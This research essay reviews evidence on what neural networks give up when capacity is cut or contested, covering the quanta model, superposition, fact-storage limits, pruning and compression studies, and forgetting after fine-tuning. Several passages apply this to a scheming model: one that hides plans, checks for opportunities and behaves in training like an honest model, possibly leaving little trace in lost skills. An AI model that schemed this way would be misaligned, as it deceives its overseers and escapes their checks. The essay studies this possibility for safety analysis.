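Skill A comes up 1,000 times as often as skill B and reduces the average loss by 500 times as much. But it takes up 10,000 times as many parameters, so it reduces the loss only a twentieth as much per parameter. If extra reasoning needs a million parameters, the network should drop A, which would raise the average loss by 0.0001 nats. Making the same room by dropping skills like B would take 10,000 of them and raise the loss by 0.002 nats.

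Dropping the skill with the lowest value per parameter works even when the extra reasoning needs little room, as long as there are plenty of small skills to fill the gaps. If the reasoning needs only 100 parameters, dropping A would by itself raise the loss more than dropping B, but it would leave 999,900 parameters over, which the network could fill with small skills it had just left out. If those skills are worth nearly as much per parameter as A, the net increase in loss is about 0.00000001 nats, a twentieth of the increase from dropping B.

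A trend in skill size with rarity would not easily change which skills should be dropped first. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* considers a model in which the kth skill needs a number of parameters proportional to k^δ. The reducible loss then falls with parameter count N as N^(−α/(1+δ)) instead of N^−α. Value per parameter falls with rank as k^−(α+1+δ), so dropping the rarest skills still sacrifices the least value per parameter freed unless δ is below −(α+1). Size would then have to shrink faster than frequency, so that a skill 1,000 times rarer than another was more than 1,000 times smaller. The limited evidence suggests the opposite, since rarer skills in that paper's number-naming transformer tended to involve more of the network.

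Irregular differences in size disrupt the rarest-first order more. Suppose half of all skills need 100 times as many parameters as the other half, regardless of how often they come up. A large skill must then be 100 times as common as a small one to be worth keeping. If α is 0.35 and the network loses a little capacity, it drops about 30 small skills for every large one. But the large skills account for about three quarters of both the capacity freed and the loss penalty, so most of the penalty comes from losing skills that are 100 times as common as the rarest ones the network still holds.

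In this example, the reducible loss still falls as N^−α, so displacing a small fraction f of the parameters still raises it by a fraction αf. Variation in size changes how that increase is distributed much more than it changes the total.

In the 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud suggests that some mechanisms may be useful very often but so hard that they appear only in large models. These would resemble skill A. If following a long argument is one of them, a network that lost some room might get worse at it while still being able to name obscure villages. The rarest-first rule therefore holds only among skills of similar size and usefulness per use.

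### Skills that rely on other skills

In the parity puzzle that supports the quanta model, every task is independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) added tasks that combine others. In one experiment, each of four simple tasks used its own four bits, and a composite task used all 16.

They trained 40 small networks with two hidden layers on a mixture of all five tasks, and 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone did, although they saw five times as many examples of it. The first layer probably works out the four simple answers and the second combines them, so the network never has to solve a 16-bit puzzle directly. Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived", and it's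 unclear how strong such effects are in ordinary text.

If one skill relies on another, their value has to be judged together. Suppose a network keeps skills that save at least 10^−10 nats per token for each parameter they use. One skill uses 1,000 parameters and comes up by itself only once in 100 million tokens, where it saves 1 nat. That is 10^−11 nats per token for each parameter, a tenth of the threshold. But ten other skills rely on it, and each uses another 100 parameters and saves 1 nat once in a million tokens. Together, the eleven skills use 2,000 parameters and save about 0.00001 nats per token, which is 50 times the threshold. The network should keep the rare skill because dropping it would disable the other ten.

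This skill is rare only if we ignore its indirect uses. If we count every token whose prediction depends on it, it comes up about ten times in a million tokens, more often than any of the skills that rely on it. The rarest-first claim holds if we count indirect uses, but then how often a subject appears in text is a poor guide to what a network can give up. For example, people seldom write about how many days each month has, but many date calculations require it.

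A network can also lose skills in groups when they share a prerequisite. Suppose 1,000 rare skills each save 1 nat once in 10 million tokens and need 100 parameters, but all rely on a mechanism that needs a million. Without counting the mechanism's parameters, each skill is worth ten times the required value per parameter. With the mechanism included, the whole group saves 0.0001 nats per token for 1.1 million parameters, which is slightly too little. The network should then drop the whole group, so making a network slightly smaller could remove an entire specialist field.

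In language, the skills that others depend on may mostly be common ones. *Neural Dynamics* describes a hierarchy in which a few widely shared routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, support many more specialised ones, such as debugging an off-by-one error in a loop. Each further level has more skills, and each skill comes up less often. If a skill's frequency is proportional to the cumulative number of skills raised to the power −(α+1), the hierarchy gives the same scaling law as the basic quanta model. A network could then drop the most specialised skills, which are also the rarest, without disabling any others. The paper assumes that language has this structure but doesn't measure it.

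A prerequisite also has extra value only if the network builds on it. The paper tests this with a two-level version of the parity puzzle, varying how often the composite tasks came up relative to the simple ones. Networks learned the simple tasks first when the ratio was 1.1, but when it was 5 they learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently by a more direct route. A network might therefore never come to depend on a very rare prerequisite.

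### What the order of learning reveals

The order in which a network learns skills does not by itself show which skills are prerequisites for others. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues describe a "domino effect", in which a network begins to make rapid progress on one skill just as it finishes learning another. This can happen because one skill depends on the other or because the two skills differ in frequency.

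They trained a two-layer network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after learning the common one. But the rare task took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long.

They attribute this to the training algorithm. Some algorithms adjust each parameter by a fixed amount and use the gradient only to decide the direction. As long as the common task has a much larger gradient, it determines the direction for nearly every parameter. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient almost vanishes and the rare task determines the directions instead. In their experiments with a simplified model, this kind of algorithm produced a robust domino effect. Plain stochastic gradient descent did not, and the time it needed to learn a skill was roughly inversely proportional to how often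 the skill was used. Adam, which they used for the parity tasks, was in between.

A further simplification is to treat parameters as a resource that training divides among the skills. If skill i has a use frequency of p_i and the network has yet to learn a fraction u_i of it, then u_i^(1/p_i) is the same for all skills at any moment. So when the network has learned 99% of one skill, it has learned 37% of a skill ten times rarer and less than 5% of one a hundred times rarer. The skills would therefore appear in order of frequency, even though none depended on another and the network had room for all of them.

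Because of the domino effect, rare skills may need far less extra training time than their frequencies suggest. Lack of training time is therefore a less likely reason for missing skills in a network trained for long enough. The effect is not evidence about which skills a network could drop with the least harm to its performance.

Nam and colleagues speculate that learning in stages also makes skills nearly independent. If the parameters useful for common skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones, the network effectively learns one skill at a time, with little interaction between them. This might explain why a model with independent skills predicted their networks so well. But their puzzle had no composite tasks, so it provides little evidence about skills that build on each other.

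### Skills spread across the network

To drop a skill and reuse its capacity, a network needs a way to separate that skill from its others. Michaud and colleagues also tested how separable skills are in their work on narrow AI. They trained networks on two groups of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and a composite of the three, then tried to remove one composite task while keeping the other.

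The researchers measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the wanted task, and then removed the neurons that mattered least. They then trained the network on the wanted task for another 1,000 steps, which is too few to learn it from scratch, so any recovery meant that some of the original mechanism had survived. Even when they removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted task, they could often still recover some ability on the unwanted one. The results varied greatly between random seeds, and in some networks the two tasks were easy to separate.

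They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. They estimated how much each neuron mattered for Python and removed the least important ones. After further training, the model predicted Python about as well as one with randomly chosen neurons removed. Either the model had no distinct set of neurons that were unnecessary for Python, or their estimates failed to find it. They didn't measure what the pruned models had lost outside Python, so the experiment can't show whether rare skills suffered more than common ones.

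These results make it doubtful that taking a tenth of a trained network's neurons would remove only its least valuable skills. But a network can rearrange itself during training. When researchers trained the parity networks further with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, the wanted task came to occupy fewer neurons, and the researchers could no longer recover the unwanted task. If extra reasoning developed gradually during training, there would be time for some rearrangement, though without such a penalty there may be little pressure to keep skills separate. The claim that the rarest skills go first is therefore about the best arrangement a network could reach, and may not describe what happens when something suddenly takes over part of a trained network.

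### Features that share dimensions

Skills are hard to separate partly because of superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) start from the idea that a network represents a feature, or a property of its input, as a direction in its internal activity. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference. When one feature is active, those with overlapping directions appear slightly active too.

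Interference matters less when features are rarely active at the same time. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of examples, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

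A network can therefore keep a feature but let it share room with others, an option that the quanta model leaves out. Elhage and colleagues found that sharing begins with the less important features and spreads to the most important ones as features become sparser.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, work out how a network should divide up its dimensions. If W_i is the vector that represents feature i, the feature's share of a dimension is

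C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. The share is 1 if no other feature overlaps with it, and 0 if the network ignores the feature. All the shares together can't exceed the number of dimensions. At the best division, a little more room would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares. The exceptions are features so important that they already have a whole dimension, and features so unimportant that they get nothing. This is the knapsack rule again, but with items that the network can cut into slices.

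Whether slicing pays depends on the returns. If each additional slice reduces the loss by less than the previous one, features should share. If it reduces the loss by more, each feature should get a whole dimension or nothing, as in the quanta model. In a simple network that Scherlis and colleagues could solve exactly, sparse features have diminishing returns and dense features have increasing returns. For sparse features, the best share is

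C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

except that it can't go below 0 or above 1. Here v_i is the feature's importance, k (the kurtosis) is larger for sparser features, and λ acts as a price of room that rises when the network has fewer dimensions.

The formula can also show which features pay when a network loses dimensions, a case the paper doesn't work through. Suppose each feature is active on a tenth of examples, which with evenly distributed strengths makes k equal to 18, and the loss of some dimensions raises λ from 1 to 1.1:

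| Importance of the feature | Share of a dimension before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.887 | 0.794 |
| 0.2 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| 0.12 | 0.003 | 0 |

The least important feature disappears, but it had almost no room to begin with. The feature with an importance of 0.9 loses over four times as much room as the one with an importance of 0.2. It also accounts for over four times as much of the extra loss, since the last slice of room has the same value for both. But the less important feature loses a larger share of its room, 22% against 10%. The most important feature keeps all of its room. Most of the extra loss therefore comes from the features in the middle, which neither the quanta model nor a uniformly coarser approximation predicts. The example is limited because its features differ in importance but are all equally rare.

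### Does lost width hurt only rare features?

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues studied how networks represent features of different frequencies. Their networks with weak superposition kept only the most frequent features. To produce strong superposition, they changed the training algorithm to push every feature's vector towards length 1. The networks then kept all the features, in overlapping directions.

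In these strongly superposed networks, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, or width. The exponent was 1.0 when feature frequencies followed a power law, 1.01 when they fell exponentially, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. Under weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. Strongly superposed networks also had a lower loss than weakly superposed ones of the same width, so dropping the rare features was not the best way to use the available dimensions.

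The explanation is geometric. If ν vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. When ν is much larger than m, κ² is close to 1/m. The error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so it also falls as 1/m. How common the features are doesn't enter into the formula.

Common features, as well as rare ones, should therefore interfere with each other more in a narrower network. In the models of Hoffmann and colleagues, parameter count grows as width to the power 2.52, so a network with a tenth fewer parameters would be about 4% narrower. Each use of a well-represented feature would then have about 4% more error, however common the feature is.

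But rare features are less likely to be well represented. Only about m²/2 vectors can all have overlaps as small as κ. In the experiments, the most frequent features got these low-overlap vectors, and the network squeezed the others into a smaller region where they overlapped much more. Some overlapped almost completely, and extra width hardly helped. If the width falls by 4%, the number of low-overlap vectors falls by about 8%, and the rarest features that had one lose it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the real division is more gradual, with rarer features getting continuously less room.

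When feature frequencies are very skewed, the crowded features can determine how fast the loss falls. The exponent for width is then about 2α, but only if α is above 0.5. For language models, the fitted α is 0.35 and the formula gives an exponent of 1, which suggests that small overlaps among the well-represented features matter most.

Crowding also depends on how many features there are. A network with a width of 4,096 has about 8.4 million good places, which is plenty for every token in its vocabulary but may not be enough for every concept and fact a large model could learn.

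Language models provide suggestive evidence. Liu and colleagues studied four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the vectors that represent tokens in the last layer. There were many more tokens than dimensions, yet every token had a nonzero vector, so they concluded that the models are strongly superposed. The average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width (its number of dimensions), though the data were noisy. After allowing for a different loss floor for each combination of model family and dataset, they found that the loss fell with width to the power −0.91. They inferred an exponent of −0.88 for the models of Hoffmann and colleagues.

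This evidence is weaker than it looks. A language model needs a vector for every token it predicts, but that doesn't mean it represents every rare fact. A village's name can consist entirely of common tokens, and the model may still not know which country the village is in. The resource model of Song and colleagues also predicts a loss proportional to 1/width, but for different reasons. Part of the loss must also come from the processing in the network's layers, which the theory doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues think this part may behave more like the approximation of a smooth function, and may matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added depth.

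When features are in strong superposition, losing width harms common features as well as rare ones. Each common feature gets only slightly worse, but these features come up so often that they can account for most of the average penalty. Rare features still tend to be harmed more per use. Facts and complex skills could still disappear completely, because a network can have room for a feature but lack the machinery to compute or use it.

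Because of superposition, extra reasoning could also share dimensions with useful features instead of displacing them. If a network stores 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, adding another 10,000 raises κ² by only 0.1%. The new features would interfere with useful ones mainly when they were active, and in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the loss was roughly proportional to the average number of active features. A plan that is active only in unusual situations might therefore do very little harm to other abilities, while constant checking for opportunities could make predictions slightly worse on every token. The parameters that compute the new features would still take up room, so sharing dimensions would reduce the harm to other abilities but not eliminate it.

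## What do networks lose when capacity is cut or contested?

The ideal test would be to train two otherwise identical networks, give one of them some reasoning that doesn't improve its predictions, and see which abilities suffer. Some existing experiments approximate this by training a network on two bodies of text that compete for its parameters. Others remove parameters from a trained network or store them less precisely. Competition during training is the closer analogue, because the network can still rearrange everything else it has learned.

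### How much room facts take

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and trained networks only on their biographies. A network can't work out random facts, so it has to store them. Each biography contains about 48 bits of information, not counting the name. Networks trained on each fact about 1,000 times stored roughly 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size and shape, while those trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

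At 2 bits per parameter, displacing 0.1% of a trillion-parameter network would use capacity that could store about 42 million such biographies. That matters only if the network is full. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters, and a trillion parameters could hold over 140 times as much. Much of that capacity must go to things other than facts, but the marginal fact in such a network is probably more obscure than anything in an encyclopedia.

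### Facts in competition with web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) made facts of this kind compete with ordinary text by training Pythia networks from scratch on a large collection of web pages mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the text, a network with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. When the share of biographies was fixed, networks below a certain size learned almost none of them, while somewhat larger networks learned most. The transitions also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

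Gu and colleagues trained the small network for 16 times as long with biographies at 20% of the text. Its accuracy stayed near zero, even though it saw each biography about 3,000 times. At 2 bits per parameter, the biographies would fit in about 7.5 million parameters, roughly a tenth of the network. But to store them, the network would have had to give up something more useful for predicting web pages.

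Gu and colleagues explain this with the knapsack argument. If the loss on web text falls as N^−α, the last parameter used for web text lowers that loss by an amount proportional to N^−(α+1). A fact is then worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold that also falls as N^−(α+1). In the quanta model, the use frequency of the last skill learned falls at the same rate.

To test this, they divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law, and found the frequency at which each network's accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold scaled as network size to the power −1.15. The loss on web text gave an α of 0.283, which predicts an exponent of −1.28. A tenfold increase in size therefore lowered the threshold by a factor of about 14, compared with a predicted 19.

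Under the measured power law, a network with 10% fewer parameters would have a 13% higher threshold. It would lose the facts in a narrow band just above its old threshold and keep the more common ones. This is probably the best direct evidence for the rarest-first rule, because each network was trained at its own size. But the facts were all of the same kind, so little besides rarity could make one more valuable than another.

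The same theory implies that a loss of capacity can fall entirely on one subject. When all the facts in a subject are equally common, a growing network stores none of them until they become worth storing, then uses all its additional capacity for them until it has stored them all. If a network with room for only some of those facts lost some capacity, it would lose facts from that subject alone. Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt transitions in real subjects, which mix facts of different frequency and difficulty.

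One of their remedies shows how much learning depends on how often the network sees each fact. A network with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When they discarded nearly half and repeated the rest more often, accuracy rose to 40%. When they discarded slightly fewer, accuracy was near zero.

Gu and colleagues found transitions similar to those for facts in a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of the line between two points. The task requires only one short formula, so the result is weak evidence about whether a network would give up the ability to follow a long argument.

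The analogy with displaced capacity is also imperfect in that web text takes capacity from the biographies because learning it reduces the loss, but reasoning that doesn't improve predictions wouldn't reduce the loss. The experiment is good evidence about what a network gives up when it is short of capacity, but it doesn't show whether such reasoning would ever take up that capacity.

### Junk that a network can hardly learn

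Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a network on a mix of useful and useless facts. An eighth of the training text described a limited set of people. The rest, which they call junk, described 100 million others, each of whom appeared at most about 0.2 times on average. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the network stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as a network trained without junk.

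Most of this effect seems to come from slower learning. After 1,000 exposures, the network trained with junk stored useful knowledge within a factor of 1.3 of what a junk-free network stored after 100. But a junk-free network also improves with more exposures, reaching about 2 bits per parameter, and the network trained with junk stored only about 40% of that.

The harm depended on more than the amount of junk text. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the network lost no useful capacity. Those people's facts amount to only about 48,000 bits, so learning them takes almost no room. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker before each useful biography, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Perhaps a network loses less useful knowledge when its input identifies the situation. If so, reasoning confined to a few recognisable situations might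 do less harm than reasoning mixed into everything.

The factor of 20 doesn't apply to scheming, because the loss rewards a network for predicting junk but rewards reasoning only if it helps with prediction.

### Rare facts in small and large models

In a less controlled comparison, Gu and colleagues tested three families of open commercial models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of varying popularity. They used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common each fact is, and recorded how popular facts had to be before a model answered 60% of them correctly. In all three families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, though the power varied.

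*Predictable Confabulations* asked models to list scholarly works on 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. The real papers recalled by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the median fell by slightly more than half with each tenfold increase in size. Larger models can apparently recall papers that are rarer in training text, although citation counts are an imperfect measure of that rarity.

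The formula fitted in that study also suggests how a small loss of capacity would affect recall of different topics. It gives the quality of recall as an S-shaped function of model size and of how much has been written about the topic. If a model lost a tenth of its parameters, its score would fall by about 0.017 on a topic where it had scored 0.5, by 0.006 where it had scored 0.9, and by only 0.003 where it had scored 0.05. The drop would be largest on topics the model recalls only partly, since it has little to lose on the most obscure ones. This is only a rough estimate, because the study compared existing models, which differ in training as well as size.

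Some comparisons suggest that weaker models lack common facts as well as rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how much of the recorded information about an entity a model could recall. GPT-5.4 recalled 24% for the least popular entities and 39% for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout recalled between 6% and 8% at every level of popularity, so it trailed GPT-5.4 by more on popular entities. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a model with 1.8 billion parameters wrote inaccurate biographies of both well-known and obscure people, while one with 70 billion was unreliable mainly on obscure people.

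These models differ far more than two networks that are identical except for some displaced capacity. A much weaker model could have a threshold above even fairly popular facts, and it would then do badly on nearly everything in the test. Neither comparison isolates size, because the parameter count of GPT-5.4 is not public and the 1.8-billion-parameter model had less thorough training than the larger one.

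A model can also encode a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates failures of recall from failures of encoding, comparing facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but the gap in recall was far wider. The gap in encoding was much larger in smaller models such as Gemma3-4B.

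So a wrong answer about an obscure Wikipedia page is weak evidence that a model as capable as Gemini 3 Pro lacks room to store facts. If it had less capacity for them, it might lose facts much rarer than those on such pages, or the facts it still stores might become harder to retrieve. A model with 4 billion parameters is more likely to lack room for the obscure pages.

### Pruned image classifiers

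Pruning sets some of a network's parameters to zero. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and removed parameters gradually during training, so the remaining ones could adjust. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average.

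Average accuracy stayed stable, but the losses were concentrated in some classes, which lost more than the others gained. The evidence for this is weak at mild levels of pruning. When Hooker and colleagues removed 30% of the parameters, 68 of the 1,000 classes showed a significant change, but about 50 would do so by chance at the threshold they used.

At 90% pruning, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones on about a tenth of the test images. Even the unpruned networks classified only 40% of these images correctly. Human reviewers judged that 44% of them required a fine distinction, such as one between two kinds of crab, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label. Each figure was 9% for other images.

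The study is better evidence that pruning harms difficult and atypical cases than that it harms rare subjects, although Hooker and colleagues describe the effect as harm to the long tail of less frequent cases. Many of the images were ambiguous or mislabelled, and most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of photographs.

### Do facts or reasoning fail first?

Studies of pruned language models first suggested that factual knowledge is the most fragile ability. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compared recall of facts with in-context learning, the use of information or examples given in the prompt. The four models tested, with 13 to 33 billion parameters, could lose only 30% to 40% of their parameters before accuracy at recalling facts fell by more than 5% in relative terms. They could lose 50% to 60% when the prompt contained the answer, and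 70% when it contradicted what they had learned. After losing 60% to 70%, they could still infer a simple classification rule from 32 examples.

Separately trained models showed the same pattern, which matters because training could fit each model's abilities to its size. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters reduced recall of facts by more than 5%, while the ability to answer from information in the prompt held up down to 6.7 billion. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the capacity needed to store facts grows in proportion to their number, while one small mechanism can support many kinds of in-context learning. Such a mechanism would be very useful per parameter, so a network short of capacity should keep it and drop facts.

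Later results suggest the opposite. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) pruned half the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with a method called Wanda. The model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% of its score on reasoning tests.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The knowledge tests are mostly multiple choice, so a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right, while a model can hardly guess the answer to an open-ended mathematics problem. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing among four options gives a fairer comparison. The following figures, calculated from the scores that von Rad and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B, show the percentage of its ability above guessing that each smaller version kept:

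| Version | Knowledge in English (MMLU) | Knowledge in several languages (Global-MMLU-Lite) | Mathematics problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the parameters pruned (Wanda) | 43% | 51% | 25% |
| 4 bits per parameter (GPTQ) | 100% | 78% | 93% |
| Half the layers removed, then distilled (Minitron-Depth) | 99% | 57% | 39% |
| Narrower layers, then distilled (Minitron-Width) | 91% | 57% | 67% |

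After pruning, the gap between knowledge and mathematics is much smaller than the original scores suggest. In the distilled models it is still large, especially in the one that lost half its layers. Distillation involves further training, so those models could adapt somewhat to their smaller size. A network that lost capacity might therefore become worse at multi-step reasoning while keeping most of its general knowledge.

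Slight damage to every step could also explain much of the loss in mathematics. Suppose a solution takes 100 tokens and one bad token spoils it. Pruning would then have to lower the chance of a good token by only about 1.4% at each step to reduce the share of problems solved from 77% to 19%. This is closer to the smooth approximation account than to the idea that the network has dropped its skill at arithmetic.

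The results on languages are also mixed. Most other languages are rarer than English in typical training text, so the rarest-first rule suggests that performance in them should fall more. It did after quantization and distillation, but pruning reduced knowledge in English at least as much as in other languages. The distillation text may also have favoured English, in which case the loss after distillation would come partly from the new training rather than the smaller size.

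Pruned models can lose abilities they had the capacity to keep. The pruning method Wanda estimates which parameters matter by running sample text through the model. Von Rad and colleagues found that using reasoning text as the sample improved the pruned models' reasoning scores by up to 50%. Allen-Zhu and Li observed that removing the last layer of a nearly full network could destroy much more than that layer's share of its knowledge. Pruning is therefore a poor guide to what a network would lack if it had less capacity from the start.

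### Does compression remove rare facts first?

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways to test whether rarity itself matters. They counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text, and considered only facts that the intact model knew. Facts with more common answers survived more damage. The median correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions, but 0.08 for codes that the model only had to copy from the prompt. This suggests that the effect concerns stored knowledge.

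Two other factors influenced what the models kept more than rarity did. Wang and Bagci found that the amount of ability kept differed by 17 percentage points between the most and least common quarters of facts, by 33 points between the tasks that the intact model performed most and least securely, and by 42 points between the least and most demanding answer formats. As an example of the effect of format, many models that failed to write an answer twice in the required format could still give it once. Arithmetic became more fragile with each number added to the sum.

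Their conclusions cover only short answers. In a preregistered test, longer tasks such as writing code and reasoning step by step did not keep a consistent place in the order, and pruning made step-by-step reasoning more fragile. That fits the losses in mathematics that von Rad and colleagues found.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found nearly the opposite. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on PopQA. The models usually kept a larger share of their original accuracy on rare entities than on popular ones, though they were still more accurate on popular ones. With 5% of its layers removed, Llama lost 19% of the answers it had got right about rare entities, and 38% to 40% of those about moderately popular and popular ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

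Wang and Bagci attribute the disagreement to measuring the popularity of the entity in the question instead of the entity in the answer. In their own data on capitals, the frequency of the capital's name predicted whether a fact survived compression, even among countries with similarly common names. The frequency of the country's name had no independent effect. They also object that Wu and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to facts the intact model knew. That objection applies to the accuracy ratios, but not to the loss rates of 19% and 38% to 40%, which count only answers that were right before compression.

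Lucky guesses could account for some of the difference. For instance, PopQA includes questions about people's occupations, and a model that has never heard of someone may still guess "politician" correctly. Such guesses probably make up a larger share of correct answers about rare entities, and a damaged model can still make them. Wang and Bagci did find that damaged models' mistakes drift towards common answers. If lucky guesses are the explanation, the questions about rare entities in the study by Wu and colleagues partly tested knowledge of common answers.

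*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) compresses the lookup tables that some language models use alongside their ordinary layers. Among PopQA questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly, compression caused more errors on less popular entities, as expected. But these tables are a separate memory, so the result may not apply to knowledge stored in the rest of a network.

Other losses have no obvious connection with rarity. In *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025), one quantized version of Qwen2.5-14B named a person's native language correctly only 39% of the time, while the other versions scored 93% or 94%. No version of a model half that size scored below 86% on the same kind of question. Evidently, a compression method can accidentally damage a particular kind of fact.

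Even when a network loses rare facts first, the reason may not be that they are the least valuable. Wang and Bagci found the same tendency when they added random noise to the parameters or deleted some at random, and random damage can't select facts by their value. The network presumably stores rare facts less robustly. This supports the prediction that rare knowledge is lost first, but it is weak evidence for the exchange argument, in which training itself gives up the rarest skills to make room for something else.

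## Would training put the cost on the cheapest skills?

The exchange argument describes the best set of skills for a given amount of room, but training may not reach that set, because stochastic gradient descent only takes small steps towards a lower loss and can get stuck. Suppose a network has a rare skill and lacks a slightly more common one of the same size. Swapping them would eventually reduce the loss, but the network may have to lose the rare skill before it can use the more common one, and the loss would rise first. This may be why a few of the small networks that Nam and colleagues trained kept a rarer skill and missed a more common one.

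The result also depends on when the extra reasoning appears. If it is there from the start, it competes for room while the other skills are forming. The rarest skills would probably lose out because they have the weakest influence on the parameters, much as rare biographies lost out to web text in the experiments of Gu and colleagues. But scheming would more likely develop late, because a schemer has to understand how it is being trained, and a network early in pretraining understands very little. Scheming would then develop in parameters that other skills already use, and could damage those skills regardless of their value.

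### What later training overwrites

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further by supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) or reinforcement learning. Either can damage existing abilities, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to recall two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained it only on new people. When the answers about the new people overlapped with those in both sets, recall of A and B declined slowly. When they overlapped only with B's, recall of B stayed mostly intact, but recall of A collapsed. Recall of A then partly recovered, although the new training included no facts from A, and finally eroded.

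They explain this with a simplified memory model, in which the network's representations of all people share a common part. If c is the size of that part and δ is the average error signal from the new facts, the representation of every old fact moves at a rate of about −cδ. Because the old facts all move together, the differences between them remain, but the network favours answers like the new ones. Once it has learned the new facts individually, normalization, which rescales its internal activity to a fixed size, reverses most of the shift. The lasting damage comes from smaller changes specific to each fact, which keep accumulating. In the transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse.

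So some of what a network seems to forget is only hidden. Recall of some facts got worse because of how their subjects and answers overlapped with the new material. These were not the rarest or least valuable facts. If late scheming had the same effect, it might do the most harm in situations that resemble the ones it responds to but call for a different response.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated tasks. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on the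 new task had moved from their original values. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment, where the size of the change in the parameters explained only 34% to 58%.

Reinforcement learning moves the outputs less because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question acceptably 25% of the time, in various ways. Keeping only the acceptable answers, in their existing proportions, gives a divergence from the original model of ln 4, or 1.4 nats. Supervised training on one particular acceptable answer, which the model gave 1% of the time, gives ln 100, or 4.6 nats. (These figures measure the divergence in the reverse direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small experiment.)

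A schemer that behaves in training just like an honest model would have nearly the same outputs, so this pattern suggests that becoming a schemer might cause little forgetting. This inference is speculative, because nobody has tested the pattern on hidden reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't know why larger shifts cause more forgetting. They list both interference between representations and limited capacity as possible reasons, so forgetting after fine-tuning is not evidence that a network was full.

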